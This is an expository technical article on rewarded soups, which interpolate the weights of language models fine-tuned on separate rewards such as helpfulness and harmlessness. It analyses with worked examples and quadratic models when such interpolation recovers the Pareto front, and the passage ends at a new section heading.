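# When interpolating the weights of single-reward policies recovers the Pareto front

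## Pareto fronts, weighted rewards and what recovering the front means

A rewarded soup is a family of language models made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, each trained to score well on a different reward. With one model trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, setting the averaging coefficient to 0 or 1 gives back one of the two originals, and each value in between gives a new model without any more training. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and its name. The hope is that these models are the best possible compromises between the rewards, the same ones that separate training runs would have found with much more compute. This can be proved under some assumptions but is false under others. Stating the claim precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning and from multi-objective optimisation, the study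 of problems with several goals at once.

### Training on one reward

A language model with weights θ defines a policy π_θ, which assigns a probability π_θ(y|x) to every response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons between responses. The reward model maps a prompt and a response to a number r(x, y), the reward. The developers then adjust θ so that the policy's responses get high rewards on average. Every run considered here starts from the same model, the reference policy π_ref with weights θ_0, which has usually been pre-trained and instruction-tuned.

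Reward models are imperfect, and hard optimisation against one tends to produce text that scores higher than it should. RLHF therefore penalises the policy π for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy shifts probability towards responses that were unlikely under π_ref.

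Now take one set of prompts D, mostly everyday questions with some hazardous requests among them, and two rewards: r_1 for helpfulness and r_2 for harmlessness. On a question about train timetables the two rewards hardly disagree. On a request for a poison recipe, r_1 favours a full answer and r_2 a refusal. Each reward has its own objective:

J_i(π) = E[r_i(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), for i = 1, 2,

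where the expectation runs over prompts from D and responses from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, set up multi-reward alignment in this form and use the same conflict over hazardous requests as their example.

Training on r_1 alone produces the expert weights θ_1, and training on r_2 alone produces θ_2. The task vector τ_i = θ_i − θ_0 is the change that training on r_i made to the weights. From here on, R_i(θ) is the value of objective i at weights θ, either the expected reward alone or the penalised J_i. The same definitions apply to both, but the resulting fronts differ.

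### Dominance and weighted rewards

Weights θ′ dominate weights θ if θ′ score at least as well on every reward and strictly better on at least one. Suppose four policies are available, with these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A (0.8, 0.3), B (0.3, 0.8), C (0.52, 0.52) and D (0.5, 0.4). C dominates D. Nothing dominates A, B or C, because switching from any of them to another policy lowers at least one score. The Pareto set consists of all weights that no other available weights dominate, and the Pareto front consists of their reward vectors. The front in this example has three points, but for a real model it is typically a curve, or a surface when there are more than two rewards.

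To pick one point on the front, the usual method is to say how much each reward counts. The preference weights μ are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and weighted-reward training is a separate fine-tuning run on the reward Σμ_i r_i. Because the μ_i sum to one, the penalty comes through unchanged:

Σμ_i J_i(π) = E[Σμ_i r_i(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

So this is an ordinary RLHF run with a blended reward. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies of multi-objective alignment still reduce the rewards to a single scalar, though not always with fixed weights.

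The problem is that each μ needs its own training run. A grid in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. A user whose preferences fall between two trained settings still has no policy trained for those preferences.

### The rewarded-soup recipe

Rame and colleagues replace the grid with one run per reward. All runs start from the same θ_0 and differ only in the reward. The developer then picks interpolation coefficients λ, again non-negative and summing to one, and averages the experts weight by weight:

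θ_λ = Σλ_i θ_i = θ_0 + Σλ_i τ_i.

The rewarded soup is the set of all policies that arise in this way, and building it takes one training run per reward. To serve a particular user, the developer tries a range of λ on validation prompts and keeps the policy that scores best by that user's standard. This requires some inference but no further training, and the chosen policy is a single network that runs as fast as any other.

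The architecture does not guarantee that this works. A network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so the average of two good networks can be a bad one. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) compares the recipe with weighted-reward training and notes that the merged policy may do poorly on every reward when the experts differ a lot. Rame and colleagues rely on the observation that networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained model tend to stay in a region where linear averages of their weights remain good. They add that this does not hold for networks trained from scratch. A small robotics experiment in *LEMUR* (2026) is consistent with this. Two policies for a simulated running robot started from the same initialisation and each learned a different reward. Their weight averages gave inadequate compromises, so a shared starting point is evidently not enough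 by itself.

### Three claims about the soup

People who say that a soup "recovers the Pareto front" may mean any of three things.

- **Connectivity.** For every λ and every reward k, R_k(Σλ_i θ_i) ≥ Σλ_i R_k(θ_i). The averaged policy scores at least the average of the experts' scores, on each reward separately. The full name is linear mode connectivity.
- **Coverage.** For every μ there is some λ such that θ_λ maximises Σμ_i R_i over all available weights. Whatever the user's linear preferences, the soup contains an optimal policy for them.
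- **Matching coefficients.** The λ in question is μ itself. A user who counts harmlessness at 30% gets the optimal policy by setting the dial to 30%.

Matching coefficients imply coverage. With coverage alone, the user must still search over λ, which takes little compute for two rewards but more for ten. Connectivity differs from both because it compares the averaged policy only with the experts. Policies whose weights are not interpolations of the experts' weights may still dominate every policy strictly between the experts, even when the rewards are well-behaved quadratics.

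Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is connectivity, and Hypothesis 2 is that the soup is a Pareto coverage set, meaning that some θ_λ attains each reward vector on the front. By their Lemma 1, if Hypothesis 2 holds, then for every μ some λ gives an optimum of the weighted reward. Neither hypothesis assumes that λ = μ. Setting them equal is a practical shortcut, which came close to optimal in an image-captioning test with two text-overlap scores as rewards.

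To prove the lemma, let θ̂ maximise Σμ_i R_i. If some θ′ dominated θ̂, θ′ would have a higher weighted sum, which contradicts the choice of θ̂. So θ̂ is Pareto-optimal, and the soup therefore contains a policy with the same reward vector and hence the same weighted sum.

A dominating θ′ is sure to have a higher weighted sum only if every μ_i is positive. Bachtler (2026) spells out this condition in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, a collection of results that the field uses without a proper reference. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the condition matters. Two actions both score 0.8 on the first reward, but one scores 0.2 on the second reward and the other 0.7. With all the weight on the first reward they tie, and training may return the worse one. The lemma still holds, because any policy that dominates a maximiser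 is itself a maximiser, and the lemma only needs some Pareto-optimal policy to dominate it. However, each expert is trained with all the weight on one reward, so where such ties exist an expert can lie off the front, which gives the soup a bad endpoint.

The converse of Lemma 1 does not hold. The optima of weighted rewards may be only a small part of the front, and a soup can contain all of them while every other policy in it is dominated. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard term "convex coverage set" for a family that contains an optimum for every linear weighting. Coverage, as defined above, is the claim that the soup is a convex coverage set, and it can be much weaker than Hypothesis 2.

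### One weight, two experts

A model with a single weight is enough to pull the claims apart. Put the experts at θ_1 = 0 and θ_2 = 1 and let each reward fall off with the square root of the distance to its expert:

R_1(θ) = −|θ|^(1/2), R_2(θ) = −|θ − 1|^(1/2).

Moving right between the experts, from 0 to 1, raises R_2 and lowers R_1, so no point in this interval dominates another. Points outside it are worse on both rewards than the nearer expert. The Pareto set is therefore exactly the interval from 0 to 1, which is also the soup, so Hypothesis 2 holds in full.

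Connectivity fails at every point strictly between the experts, where each reward is below the corresponding weighted average of the experts' scores. The size of the shortfall varies. At the midpoint, each reward is −√0.5, about −0.71, while the average of the experts' scores (0 and −1) is −0.5.

With μ = (½, ½), the weighted score is −0.71 at the midpoint and −0.5 at either expert, so weighted-reward training would settle on an expert. The same happens with other preference weights. For μ = (0.7, 0.3), the best weighted score is −0.3, at θ_1, whereas the soup with λ = μ is at θ = 0.3 and scores about −0.63. Coverage holds here, but only because the optimum is always one of the two experts, which the developer already had before averaging. Matching coefficients fail for every μ that gives both rewards some weight.

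The square root is one member of a family. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2026), in *BONO-Bench*, build test problems for optimisation algorithms by raising a distance to a power p, and when both objectives share their curvature, p alone decides the shape of the front. With R_i = −|θ − θ_i|^p in the one-weight model, the experts, the soup and the Pareto set are the same for every p. The claims are not:

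| Power p | Each reward at the midpoint (experts' average: −0.5) | Connectivity | Coverage | Matching coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | −0.71 | fails | holds, using only the experts | fail |
| 1 | −0.5 | holds with equality | holds | only at equal weights |
| 2 | −0.25 | holds | holds | hold for every μ |
| 3 | −0.125 | holds | holds | only at equal weights |

(The last column excludes the trivial case in which one reward has all the weight.) For p above 1, setting the derivative of the weighted reward to zero gives θ/(1 − θ) = (μ_2/μ_1)^(1/(p−1)). The right-hand side equals μ_2/μ_1 for every μ only when p = 2. At p = 3, a user with μ = (0.8, 0.2) needs λ = (0.67, 0.33). Setting λ = μ instead gives a policy that is somewhat too helpful and not harmless enough for that user.

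### Supported and unsupported points

Geometry explains why weighted sums fail at p = ½. Each available policy is a point in the plane, with R_1 on the horizontal axis and R_2 on the vertical. For a fixed μ, policies with equal weighted reward lie on a straight line, and parallel lines further up and to the right have higher weighted reward. Maximising the weighted reward means sliding the line in that direction as far as it can go while still touching the set of points. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same picture for any number of rewards, as a hyperplane sweeping over the space of objectives.

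A straight line can make its last contact only on the edge of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. Pareto-optimal points that some weighting reaches in this way are called supported, and the remaining Pareto-optimal points are unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that the weighted-sum method may miss unsupported points when the feasible set is discrete or non-convex. (Bachtler warns that the literature contains several conflicting definitions of "supported". The one here requires a point to be Pareto-optimal and to be optimal for at least one μ.)

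In the four-policy example, C is unsupported because its weighted reward is 0.52 for any weights, while the better of A and B always reaches at least 0.55. In the one-weight example at p = ½, the front is the quarter of the unit circle R_1² + R_2² = 1 that runs from (0, −1) to (−1, 0) and bulges towards low rewards. The sliding line last touches this front at one of its ends. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states more generally that linear aggregation finds only the extreme solutions when a front curves this way.

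The soup does contain the interior of that quarter circle. A user whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of the two rewards should still choose an expert, but one who cares about the worse of the two scores should choose the midpoint, where that score is −0.71 instead of −1. Tchebycheff scalarisation formalises the second preference by minimising the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each reward. Qiu and colleagues show that it can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, supported or not. In the same work, they point out that on a straight stretch of a front, which corresponds to p = 1, a single μ makes all the policies tie and every other μ selects one of the ends. Weighted-reward training therefore offers almost no control over which compromise it produces there.

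### Stretching the rewards

All four rows of the table have the same Pareto set because their objectives are strictly increasing functions of one another. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger and colleagues, 2018) proves that applying a strictly increasing function to each objective leaves the Pareto set unchanged. Dominance depends only on which of two scores is higher, and a strictly increasing function preserves that order. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) extends the result to problems with constraints, and notes that raising the convex function x² to a small enough power makes it non-convex. The square-root example is of this type, since it is the fourth root of the squared distance.

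The experts also stay the same when a reward is replaced by an increasing function of it, since the same weights maximise both. Hypothesis 2 therefore depends only on how each reward ranks the available weights. Connectivity and matching coefficients depend on the actual reward values, and even a change of units can make matching coefficients fail. If R_2 is multiplied by ten, a user with μ = (½, ½) now wants what a user with μ = (1/11, 10/11) wanted before. The soup is the same and still covers every preference, but a given μ may need a different λ. Coverage, or better still Hypothesis 2, therefore has a stronger claim to be the property that matters, while λ = μ looks like a convenience that depends on how the rewards are scaled.

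In RLHF, the invariance applies to increasing functions of R_i(θ), the value of a whole policy. It may fail for increasing functions of r_i(x, y), the score of a single response, because the averaging comes afterwards. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, and another scores 1 on 60% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.5. If we take the square root of every response's score, the first has the higher mean, about 0.71 against 0.6. Reshaping a reward model's output can therefore change both the Pareto set and the experts.

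### What a front is relative to

A policy is Pareto-optimal only among the alternatives that count as available, and different choices of alternatives give different fronts.

The widest set of policies includes every possible assignment of probabilities to responses, and its front has no unsupported points. Given any two policies, we can build a third that tosses a coin for each prompt to choose which of them answers. This third policy earns the average of their expected rewards, and its KL penalty is at most the average of theirs because KL divergence is convex. The front therefore cannot fall below the straight line between two of its points. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for finite decision problems without a KL term. They show that strictly positive weights find every Pareto-optimal policy and no others when all stochastic policies are allowed, but may miss some when only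 deterministic policies are allowed. Zhong and colleagues prove a similar theorem for language models, assuming that the model can represent every distribution over responses. They call their assumptions easy to satisfy. No network with a fixed number of weights satisfies this one exactly, but a large model may come close enough on the prompts that matter.

A developer who must choose one set of weights for a single network can't toss a coin between the experts. Averaging two sets of weights differs from averaging two sets of output probabilities. In the one-weight example at p = ½, a coin toss between the experts earns −0.5 on each reward and dominates the midpoint. The midpoint is Pareto-optimal among single settings of the weight, but not if the developer is willing to keep both experts loaded and alternate between them.

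Lu and colleagues take the restricted view and argue that fixed reward weights are unsuitable for language models because the map from weights to objectives is highly non-linear and non-convex. This is compatible with the theorems about all stochastic policies, which concern a larger set. Their experiments do not quite settle how much of a real model's front is unsupported. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and scaled the reward up whenever a checkpoint extended the front found so far. When the starting weights favoured accuracy, average accuracy along the front rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and average length fell from 701 tokens to 619. When the starting weights were equal, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. The gains could come from reaching unsupported points, but they could equally come from the model learning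 different objectives at different speeds, which Lu and colleagues also report.

In practice nobody knows the true front of a large model, even among single settings of its weights. Rame and colleagues acknowledge this. They define the available weights as those that one shared fine-tuning procedure can reach, and they test Hypothesis 2 by comparing the soup with weighted-reward runs that use the same data, algorithm and hyperparameters. Agreement in this test shows that the soup matches those runs, but it doesn't establish Pareto optimality, because the runs can stop short of their optimum and even perfect runs would find only supported points. In the captioning task, they trained an additional policy on the equally weighted rewards, and interpolating between it and the two experts gave a better front than interpolating between the experts alone, so the original soup was not a Pareto coverage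 set.

The KL penalty also changes which policies are on the front. Suppose policy P scores (0.70, 0.60) on the two rewards with a KL divergence of 4 from the reference policy, and policy Q scores (0.72, 0.62) with a divergence of 10. Q dominates P on rewards alone, but with β = 0.05 the penalised values are (0.50, 0.40) for P and (0.22, 0.12) for Q, so P dominates Q. Published comparisons differ in which values they plot. Rame and colleagues trained their language models with KL coefficients of 0.05 for summarisation and 0.2 for other tasks, then plotted the rewards without the penalty. Wang and colleagues plot the penalised values because fine-tuning maximises them. The penalised values are also the natural choice for the theory. RLHF at best produces an expert that maximises the penalised objective J_i, so a theorem that assumes each expert maximises its own objective applies only if that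 objective includes the penalty.

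## Quadratic rewards with shared curvature

In the one-weight model, all three claims held when each reward fell off with the square of the distance to its expert. A language model has billions of weights, and a reward can fall off steeply in some directions of weight space and hardly at all in others. Whether the soup is optimal then depends on how these steep and shallow directions compare across rewards.

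A quadratic reward has the form

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − (θ − θ_i)ᵀH_i(θ − θ_i),

with its maximum at the expert θ_i. The curvature H_i is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per weight, and the product (θ − θ_i)ᵀH_i(θ − θ_i) is a single number, the reward lost in moving from θ_i to θ. We take H_i to be positive definite, which means that every move away from the expert loses something. (Strictly, the second derivatives of R_i form the matrix −2H_i, but the sign and the factor change none of the results below.)

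The quadratic form is a natural starting point, although no real reward is exactly quadratic in a network's weights. As Glasmachers (2018) notes in *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems*, every twice continuously differentiable function is locally close to its second-order Taylor expansion. Around an optimum with positive definite curvature, that expansion has this form.

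### The weighted optimum

A weighted sum of quadratics is itself quadratic, so here we can write down the result of perfect weighted-reward training. The gradient of Σμ_iR_i is −2Σμ_iH_i(θ − θ_i). Setting it to zero gives the stationarity equation

Σμ_iH_i(θ − θ_i) = 0,

and solving for θ gives

θ*(μ) = (Σμ_iH_i)⁻¹ Σμ_iH_iθ_i.

The solution is unique because Σμ_iH_i is positive definite. It is still a weighted average of the experts, but the weights are matrices instead of the single numbers used in a soup. A soup gives expert i the same coefficient λ_i in every direction, while the true optimum can stay near each expert in the directions where that expert's reward is steep.

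Designers of test problems for optimisation algorithms know this formula well. Toure and colleagues derive it for two objectives, and *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* gives it for any number. It also appears in research on combining fine-tuned networks. In *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) write it in terms of task vectors and obtain plain weight averaging when every curvature is the identity matrix.

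The COBI paper also proves that the weighted optima θ*(μ) are the entire Pareto set when all objectives are quadratics of this kind. There are no unsupported points, so a soup that contains an optimum for every μ contains the whole Pareto set. This removes the distinction between coverage and Hypothesis 2 that mattered for the square-root rewards.

With two rewards, the Pareto set is a smooth curve in weight space from θ_1 to θ_2. Toure and colleagues show that the front always bulges towards high rewards and derive its slope at both ends. Close to expert 1, a small step along the curve raises reward 2 in proportion to the step's length but lowers reward 1 only in proportion to the length squared, so the first gains in reward 2 require very little loss of reward 1. The soup is the straight segment between the same two endpoints, so it recovers the Pareto set only if the curve is straight.

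### Proportional curvatures

Suppose that all rewards have the same curvature up to scale, H_i = c_iH with positive numbers c_i. The matrix H then cancels from the formula:

θ*(μ) = Σμ_ic_iθ_i / Σμ_ic_i.

The optimum is a weighted average of the experts with coefficients λ_i = μ_ic_i / Σμ_jc_j. These coefficients are non-negative and sum to one, so the optimum lies in the convex hull of the experts, which is the soup. Conversely, every λ is optimal for the user whose preference weights are proportional to λ_i/c_i. The soup and the Pareto set therefore contain the same policies, for any number of rewards.

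The matrix H can be any positive definite matrix, as long as it is the same for every reward. Its curvature may be a thousand times greater in one direction than in another, and it may couple the weights in complicated ways. Rame and colleagues prove a narrower case in their Lemma 2, where each H_i is a multiple of the identity matrix, so each reward falls off equally fast in all directions. A transformer is unlikely to meet that condition, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Other applications of the recipe also use quadratic approximations. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), for example, interpolates between two generators of traffic scenarios, one trained to produce dangerous situations and the other realistic ones, and uses a quadratic approximation to derive how far the mixture falls short of the optimum.

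Proportional curvatures give connectivity and coverage, but λ = μ is right for every user only if the scales c_i are also equal. Suppose c_1 = 3 and c_2 = 1, so reward 1 falls off three times as fast. A user with μ = (½, ½) should set λ = (0.75, 0.25). Setting λ = μ instead leaves the weighted reward 0.5 units below the experts' own scores, compared with 0.375 at the correct setting (one unit is the reward that c = 1 would lose over the whole distance between the experts). Rescaling a reward rescales its c_i, so changing its units can make λ = μ wrong.

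### The exact condition for two rewards

Proportional curvatures are sufficient. To find out what is necessary, we write the points on the segment from expert 1 to expert 2 as θ_1 + tΔ, where Δ = θ_2 − θ_1 and t is the coefficient λ_2.

Two numbers describe the rewards along this segment. Let Δ_1 = ΔᵀH_1Δ be the amount of reward 1 lost by using expert 2 instead of expert 1, and Δ_2 = ΔᵀH_2Δ the amount of reward 2 lost by using expert 1 instead of expert 2. At the point t, reward 1 is t²Δ_1 below its maximum and reward 2 is (1 − t)²Δ_2 below its own. The best point on the segment for preference weights μ is therefore

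t = μ_2Δ_2 / (μ_1Δ_1 + μ_2Δ_2).

A developer can measure Δ_1 and Δ_2 by scoring each expert on the other expert's reward. If they are equal, the best interpolation is λ = μ. If they differ, dividing each reward by its Δ_i makes them equal.

The rewards along the segment depend on the curvatures only through Δ_1 and Δ_2. Two pairs of rewards with the same Δ_1 and Δ_2 therefore give soups with identical fronts, even if one soup is optimal and the other is not. In either case, the soup's midpoint loses only a quarter of Δ_1 and a quarter of Δ_2, so the front bulges well above the straight line between the experts' rewards. A plot of the soup's front therefore can't show whether better policies exist off the segment.

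To check optimality we need the stationarity equation. Substituting θ = θ_1 + tΔ gives

μ_1t·H_1Δ = μ_2(1 − t)·H_2Δ.

The left side is a multiple of the fixed vector H_1Δ, and the right side is a multiple of the fixed vector H_2Δ. When both preference weights are positive, the equation has a solution only if these two vectors are parallel. In that case, H_1Δ = kH_2Δ for some positive number k, and t = μ_2/(μ_1k + μ_2) solves the equation for every μ.

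Because H_1Δ and H_2Δ do not depend on μ, the segment contains the optimum either for every preference weight or only for the two that put all the weight on a single reward. In the second case, no policy strictly between the experts is Pareto-optimal, because every Pareto-optimal policy is the optimum for some preference weight.

In Glasmachers's statement of the parallel condition, the Pareto set is the segment when Δ is a generalised eigenvector of the pair (H_1, H_2). Glasmachers uses this condition to construct nine classes of test problem with straight Pareto sets, and the two objectives share their curvature in only three of them. In the others, one objective may be equally steep in all directions while the other is not, or the two may be steep along different axes. In a simple case, two experts differ only in their first weight, and the diagonal curvatures are (1, 9) and (1, 2). These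 curvatures are not proportional, but the soup is still optimal because the mismatch is in the second weight, on which the experts agree.

The gradient of reward 1 at expert 2 is −2H_1Δ, and the gradient of reward 2 at expert 1 is 2H_2Δ. The condition for the soup to be optimal holds exactly when these two gradients point in opposite directions. If the rewards were quadratic, a developer could test this with two gradient estimates, without measuring curvature.

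Shared curvature is thus a stronger condition than the theorem requires, but the weaker condition seems unlikely to hold without it. When the curvatures are proportional, H_1Δ and H_2Δ are parallel for every Δ. If H_1 and H_2 are unrelated matrices for a model with d weights, the two vectors are typically parallel for only d directions of Δ, and the difference between the two trained policies' weights would have to lie exactly along one of them.

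The condition for approximate recovery is weaker. Let g = μ_1t·H_1Δ − μ_2(1 − t)·H_2Δ be the residual of the stationarity equation at the best t. The soup's weighted reward is then below the optimum by gᵀ(μ_1H_1 + μ_2H_2)⁻¹g, which is small when H_1Δ and H_2Δ are nearly parallel.

### How large the gap can be

Rame and colleagues bound this gap in their Lemma 3. They consider two rewards with diagonal curvatures, so each weight j has its own curvature, η_1^j under reward 1 and η_2^j under reward 2, and no two weights interact. They justify this assumption with an earlier observation that the Hessians of neural networks are diagonally dominant, especially towards the end of training.

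The first step of the proof is to maximise the weighted reward one weight at a time. The optimum for weight j lies between the two experts' values for that weight, at the coefficient

λ̂^j = μ_2η_2^j / (μ_1η_1^j + μ_2η_2^j).

Each weight has its own ideal coefficient, but the soup must use the same coefficient for all weights. The ideal coefficients can be far apart, as in an example by Toure and colleagues. One objective has its optimum at zero in all ten coordinates and the other has its optimum at one. The curvatures rise from 1 to 100 for the first objective and from 1 to 10 for the second. When the two curvature matrices count equally, the Pareto-optimal point is at 0.5 in the first coordinate and only 0.09 in the last.

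In the second step, Rame and colleagues show that a soup with coefficient t falls short of the optimum by

Σ_j p_j(t − λ̂^j)², with p_j = (μ_1η_1^j + μ_2η_2^j)(θ_1^j − θ_2^j)².

The best t is the average of the ideal coefficients, weighted by p_j, and the remaining gap is their weighted variance times Σp_j. A model parameter contributes to the gap only if its value differs between the experts and at least one reward is sensitive to it.

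The third step bounds the variance. Let M be the largest factor by which the two curvatures differ on any weight, the maximum over j of η_1^j/η_2^j and η_2^j/η_1^j. This ratio limits how far the ideal coefficients can spread. A standard result, the Bhatia–Davis inequality, holds that a quantity between a and b with mean m has a variance of at most (b − m)(m − a). Putting these together gives

gap ≤ μ_1²μ_2²(MΔ_1 − Δ_2)(MΔ_2 − Δ_1) / [(μ_1μ_2(M − 1)² + M)(μ_1Δ_1 + μ_2Δ_2)].

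When Δ_1 = Δ_2, the bound simplifies to

gap ≤ Δ_1 · μ_1²μ_2²(M − 1)² / (μ_1μ_2(M − 1)² + M).

At μ = (½, ½), the best interpolation has a weighted loss of Δ_1/4, where the weighted loss is the amount by which the weighted reward falls short of having both rewards at their maxima. The bound then becomes (Δ_1/4)·((M − 1)/(M + 1))², which gives the following values:

| Ratio M | Largest possible gap, as a share of Δ_1 | Share of the soup's loss that weighted-reward training could avoid |
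|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | 36% |
| 10 | 17% | 67% |
| 100 | 24% | 96% |

Rame and colleagues describe their result as a proof that the two hypotheses approximately hold for quadratic rewards with co-diagonalisable curvatures, meaning curvatures that become diagonal in the same coordinates. Co-diagonalisability by itself only bounds the gap, and for large M the bound allows nearly all of the soup's loss to be avoidable. When the rewards are scaled so that Δ_1 = Δ_2, only M = 1 guarantees that there is no gap, which means the curvatures are equal. If the scales differ, the first form of the bound is also zero when one curvature is M times the other. A large M doesn't prove that there is a gap, because the largest ratio may belong to a weight on which the experts agree.

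A very large M can describe two rewards that depend on different weights. Weighted-reward training can then nearly maximize both rewards by setting each weight to suit the reward that depends on it, whereas the midpoint of the soup sets every weight halfway and loses a quarter of Δ_1 and Δ_2. Rame and colleagues explain the soup's weaker results with antagonistic rewards by arguing that more diverse rewards have more different curvatures, and hence a larger M and a looser guarantee. That may be so, but M measures whether the rewards are sensitive to the same weights, and two rewards that are can still be maximized by opposite values of those weights. In that case M can equal 1, and the soup is optimal however strongly the rewards conflict.

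For two rewards, the curvatures don't need to be diagonal. Any two positive definite matrices can be made diagonal by the same linear change of coordinates, which is a standard result in linear algebra. This change maps straight segments to straight segments and leaves the reward values unchanged, so the proof still holds in the new coordinates. The ratio M must then be computed in those coordinates, and it may be impossible to infer M from the diagonal entries of the original matrices.

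Suppose the curvature matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) for reward 1, and (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1) for reward 2. Then M = 9, because reward 1 curves nine times as steeply as reward 2 along (1, 1), and the reverse holds along (1, −1). Comparing only the diagonals, which are identical, would give M = 1. With experts at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and equal preference weights, the soup at their midpoint has a weighted loss of 0.25, while the optimum, at (0.5, −0.4), has a loss of 0.09. No average of the experts can reach this optimum, because both have a second weight of zero. Schäpermeier and Kerschke allow for the same effect in their test problems, where the curve between two optima can leave a box that contains both.

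### An example with two weights

In the diagonal case, suppose the experts are at θ_1 = (0, 0) and θ_2 = (1, 1), with diagonal curvatures (4, 1) for reward 1 and (1, 4) for reward 2. Reward 1 depends mostly on the first weight and reward 2 mostly on the second. Each expert loses 5 on the other's reward, so Δ_1 = Δ_2 = 5. Let μ = (½, ½).

The averaged curvature ½H_1 + ½H_2 is 2.5 times the identity matrix, and ½H_1θ_1 + ½H_2θ_2 = (0.5, 2). Dividing this vector by 2.5 gives the optimum θ* = (0.2, 0.8). At θ*, the loss for reward 1 is 4·0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8. The loss for reward 2 is the same by symmetry, so the weighted loss is also 0.8.

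On the segment, the weighted loss at (t, t) is 2.5t² + 2.5(1 − t)². It is smallest at t = ½, where the loss in each reward is 1.25. The gap is 0.45, which equals the bound for M = 4 (9% of 5). The bound is exact here because the two ideal coefficients, 0.2 and 0.8, are as far apart as M = 4 permits.

| Weights | Loss on reward 1 | Loss on reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Expert 2, (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |
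| Soup midpoint, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Weighted optimum, (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The optimum is better than the midpoint on both rewards, so the midpoint isn't Pareto-optimal. No other policy strictly between the experts is either, because H_1Δ = (4, 1) and H_2Δ = (1, 4) are not parallel. Changing λ therefore doesn't help, but using a separate coefficient for each weight would. Merging methods that use curvature are based on this idea.

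Connectivity nevertheless holds by a wide margin. The experts' average loss on each reward is 2.5, twice the loss at the midpoint. Connectivity holds for all quadratic rewards, whatever their curvatures, because they are concave. Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, give the general formula for the margin. In a quadratic model, the merged network improves on the average of the networks being merged by their variance in weight space, with each direction weighted by its curvature. For two experts, that improvement is λ_1λ_2Δ_k on reward k. It grows as the experts move apart, and it doesn't depend on how the two curvatures compare.

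Choi and Kim's experiments show the same combination in a real network, though with supervised training instead of rewards. They divided 136 vision-and-language tasks into four groups, fine-tuned a copy of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL on each group, and averaged the weights of the four copies. They tested all ten straight paths between pairs of copies and between each copy and the average. The loss never rose above the linear interpolation of the losses at a path's endpoints, which is clear evidence of linear connectivity. But a single model trained on all the tasks together, the supervised counterpart of weighted-reward training, had a much lower training loss than the merged model: 0.709 compared with 1.198 after half an epoch, and 0.064 compared with 1.330 after six epochs.

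The merged model did better on new data, with a mean score of 57.0 on eight benchmarks against 54.3 for joint training. Choi and Kim attribute this to the regularising effect of averaging. The merged model was arguably the better product, but it was far from optimal on the objective that both procedures trained on, and the theorems here are about maximising that objective.

### Whether staying close to the base model helps

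The usual defence of the quadratic analysis is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Rame and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps the experts from drifting apart, and that their two hypotheses can be justified theoretically when the weights remain close. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar argument based on a bound on the merging error, in which models fine-tuned from one checkpoint have tighter guarantees because they are closer together.

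The quadratic form is accurate when the weights are close together. The error of a second-order Taylor expansion shrinks with the cube of the distance, faster than the quadratic term itself, so each reward's curvature is nearly constant over a small enough region. But the optimality of the soup also requires the curvatures of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards to match, and closeness does not make them match.

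We can see this by shrinking the example tenfold, to experts at (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1). The optimum moves to (0.02, 0.08), and all the losses become a hundred times smaller: 0.008 at the optimum, 0.0125 at the midpoint of the soup, and 0.05 for each expert on the other's reward. The gap falls from 0.45 to 0.0045, but it is still 9% of Δ_1, and the midpoint's loss is still 56% higher than the optimum's. Moving the experts closer together reduces the gap and the difference in reward between the experts in the same proportion. If that difference is large enough for a user to care about the setting of λ, the relative gap is what matters. For given preference weights, its bound depends on M and the ratio of Δ_1 to Δ_2, but not on the distance between the experts.

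Another lemma by Rame and colleagues (their Lemma 4) has the same problem. It shows that a network with averaged weights behaves almost like an ensemble that averages the experts' outputs, and that the rewards of the two differ by a term of order ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖². In the quadratic model, Δ_1, Δ_2 and the gap are also of that order, so the error allowed by the lemma can be as large as these quantities. Even if the averaged network matched the ensemble exactly, that would not show that the ensemble is optimal.

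Some evidence also suggests that the distance between experts is not decisive in practice. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs for news summarisation and image captioning, expecting that longer training might push the experts too far apart, but the soups still did well. The experiments date from 2023 and used LLaMA-7b as the language model.

### Measured curvatures

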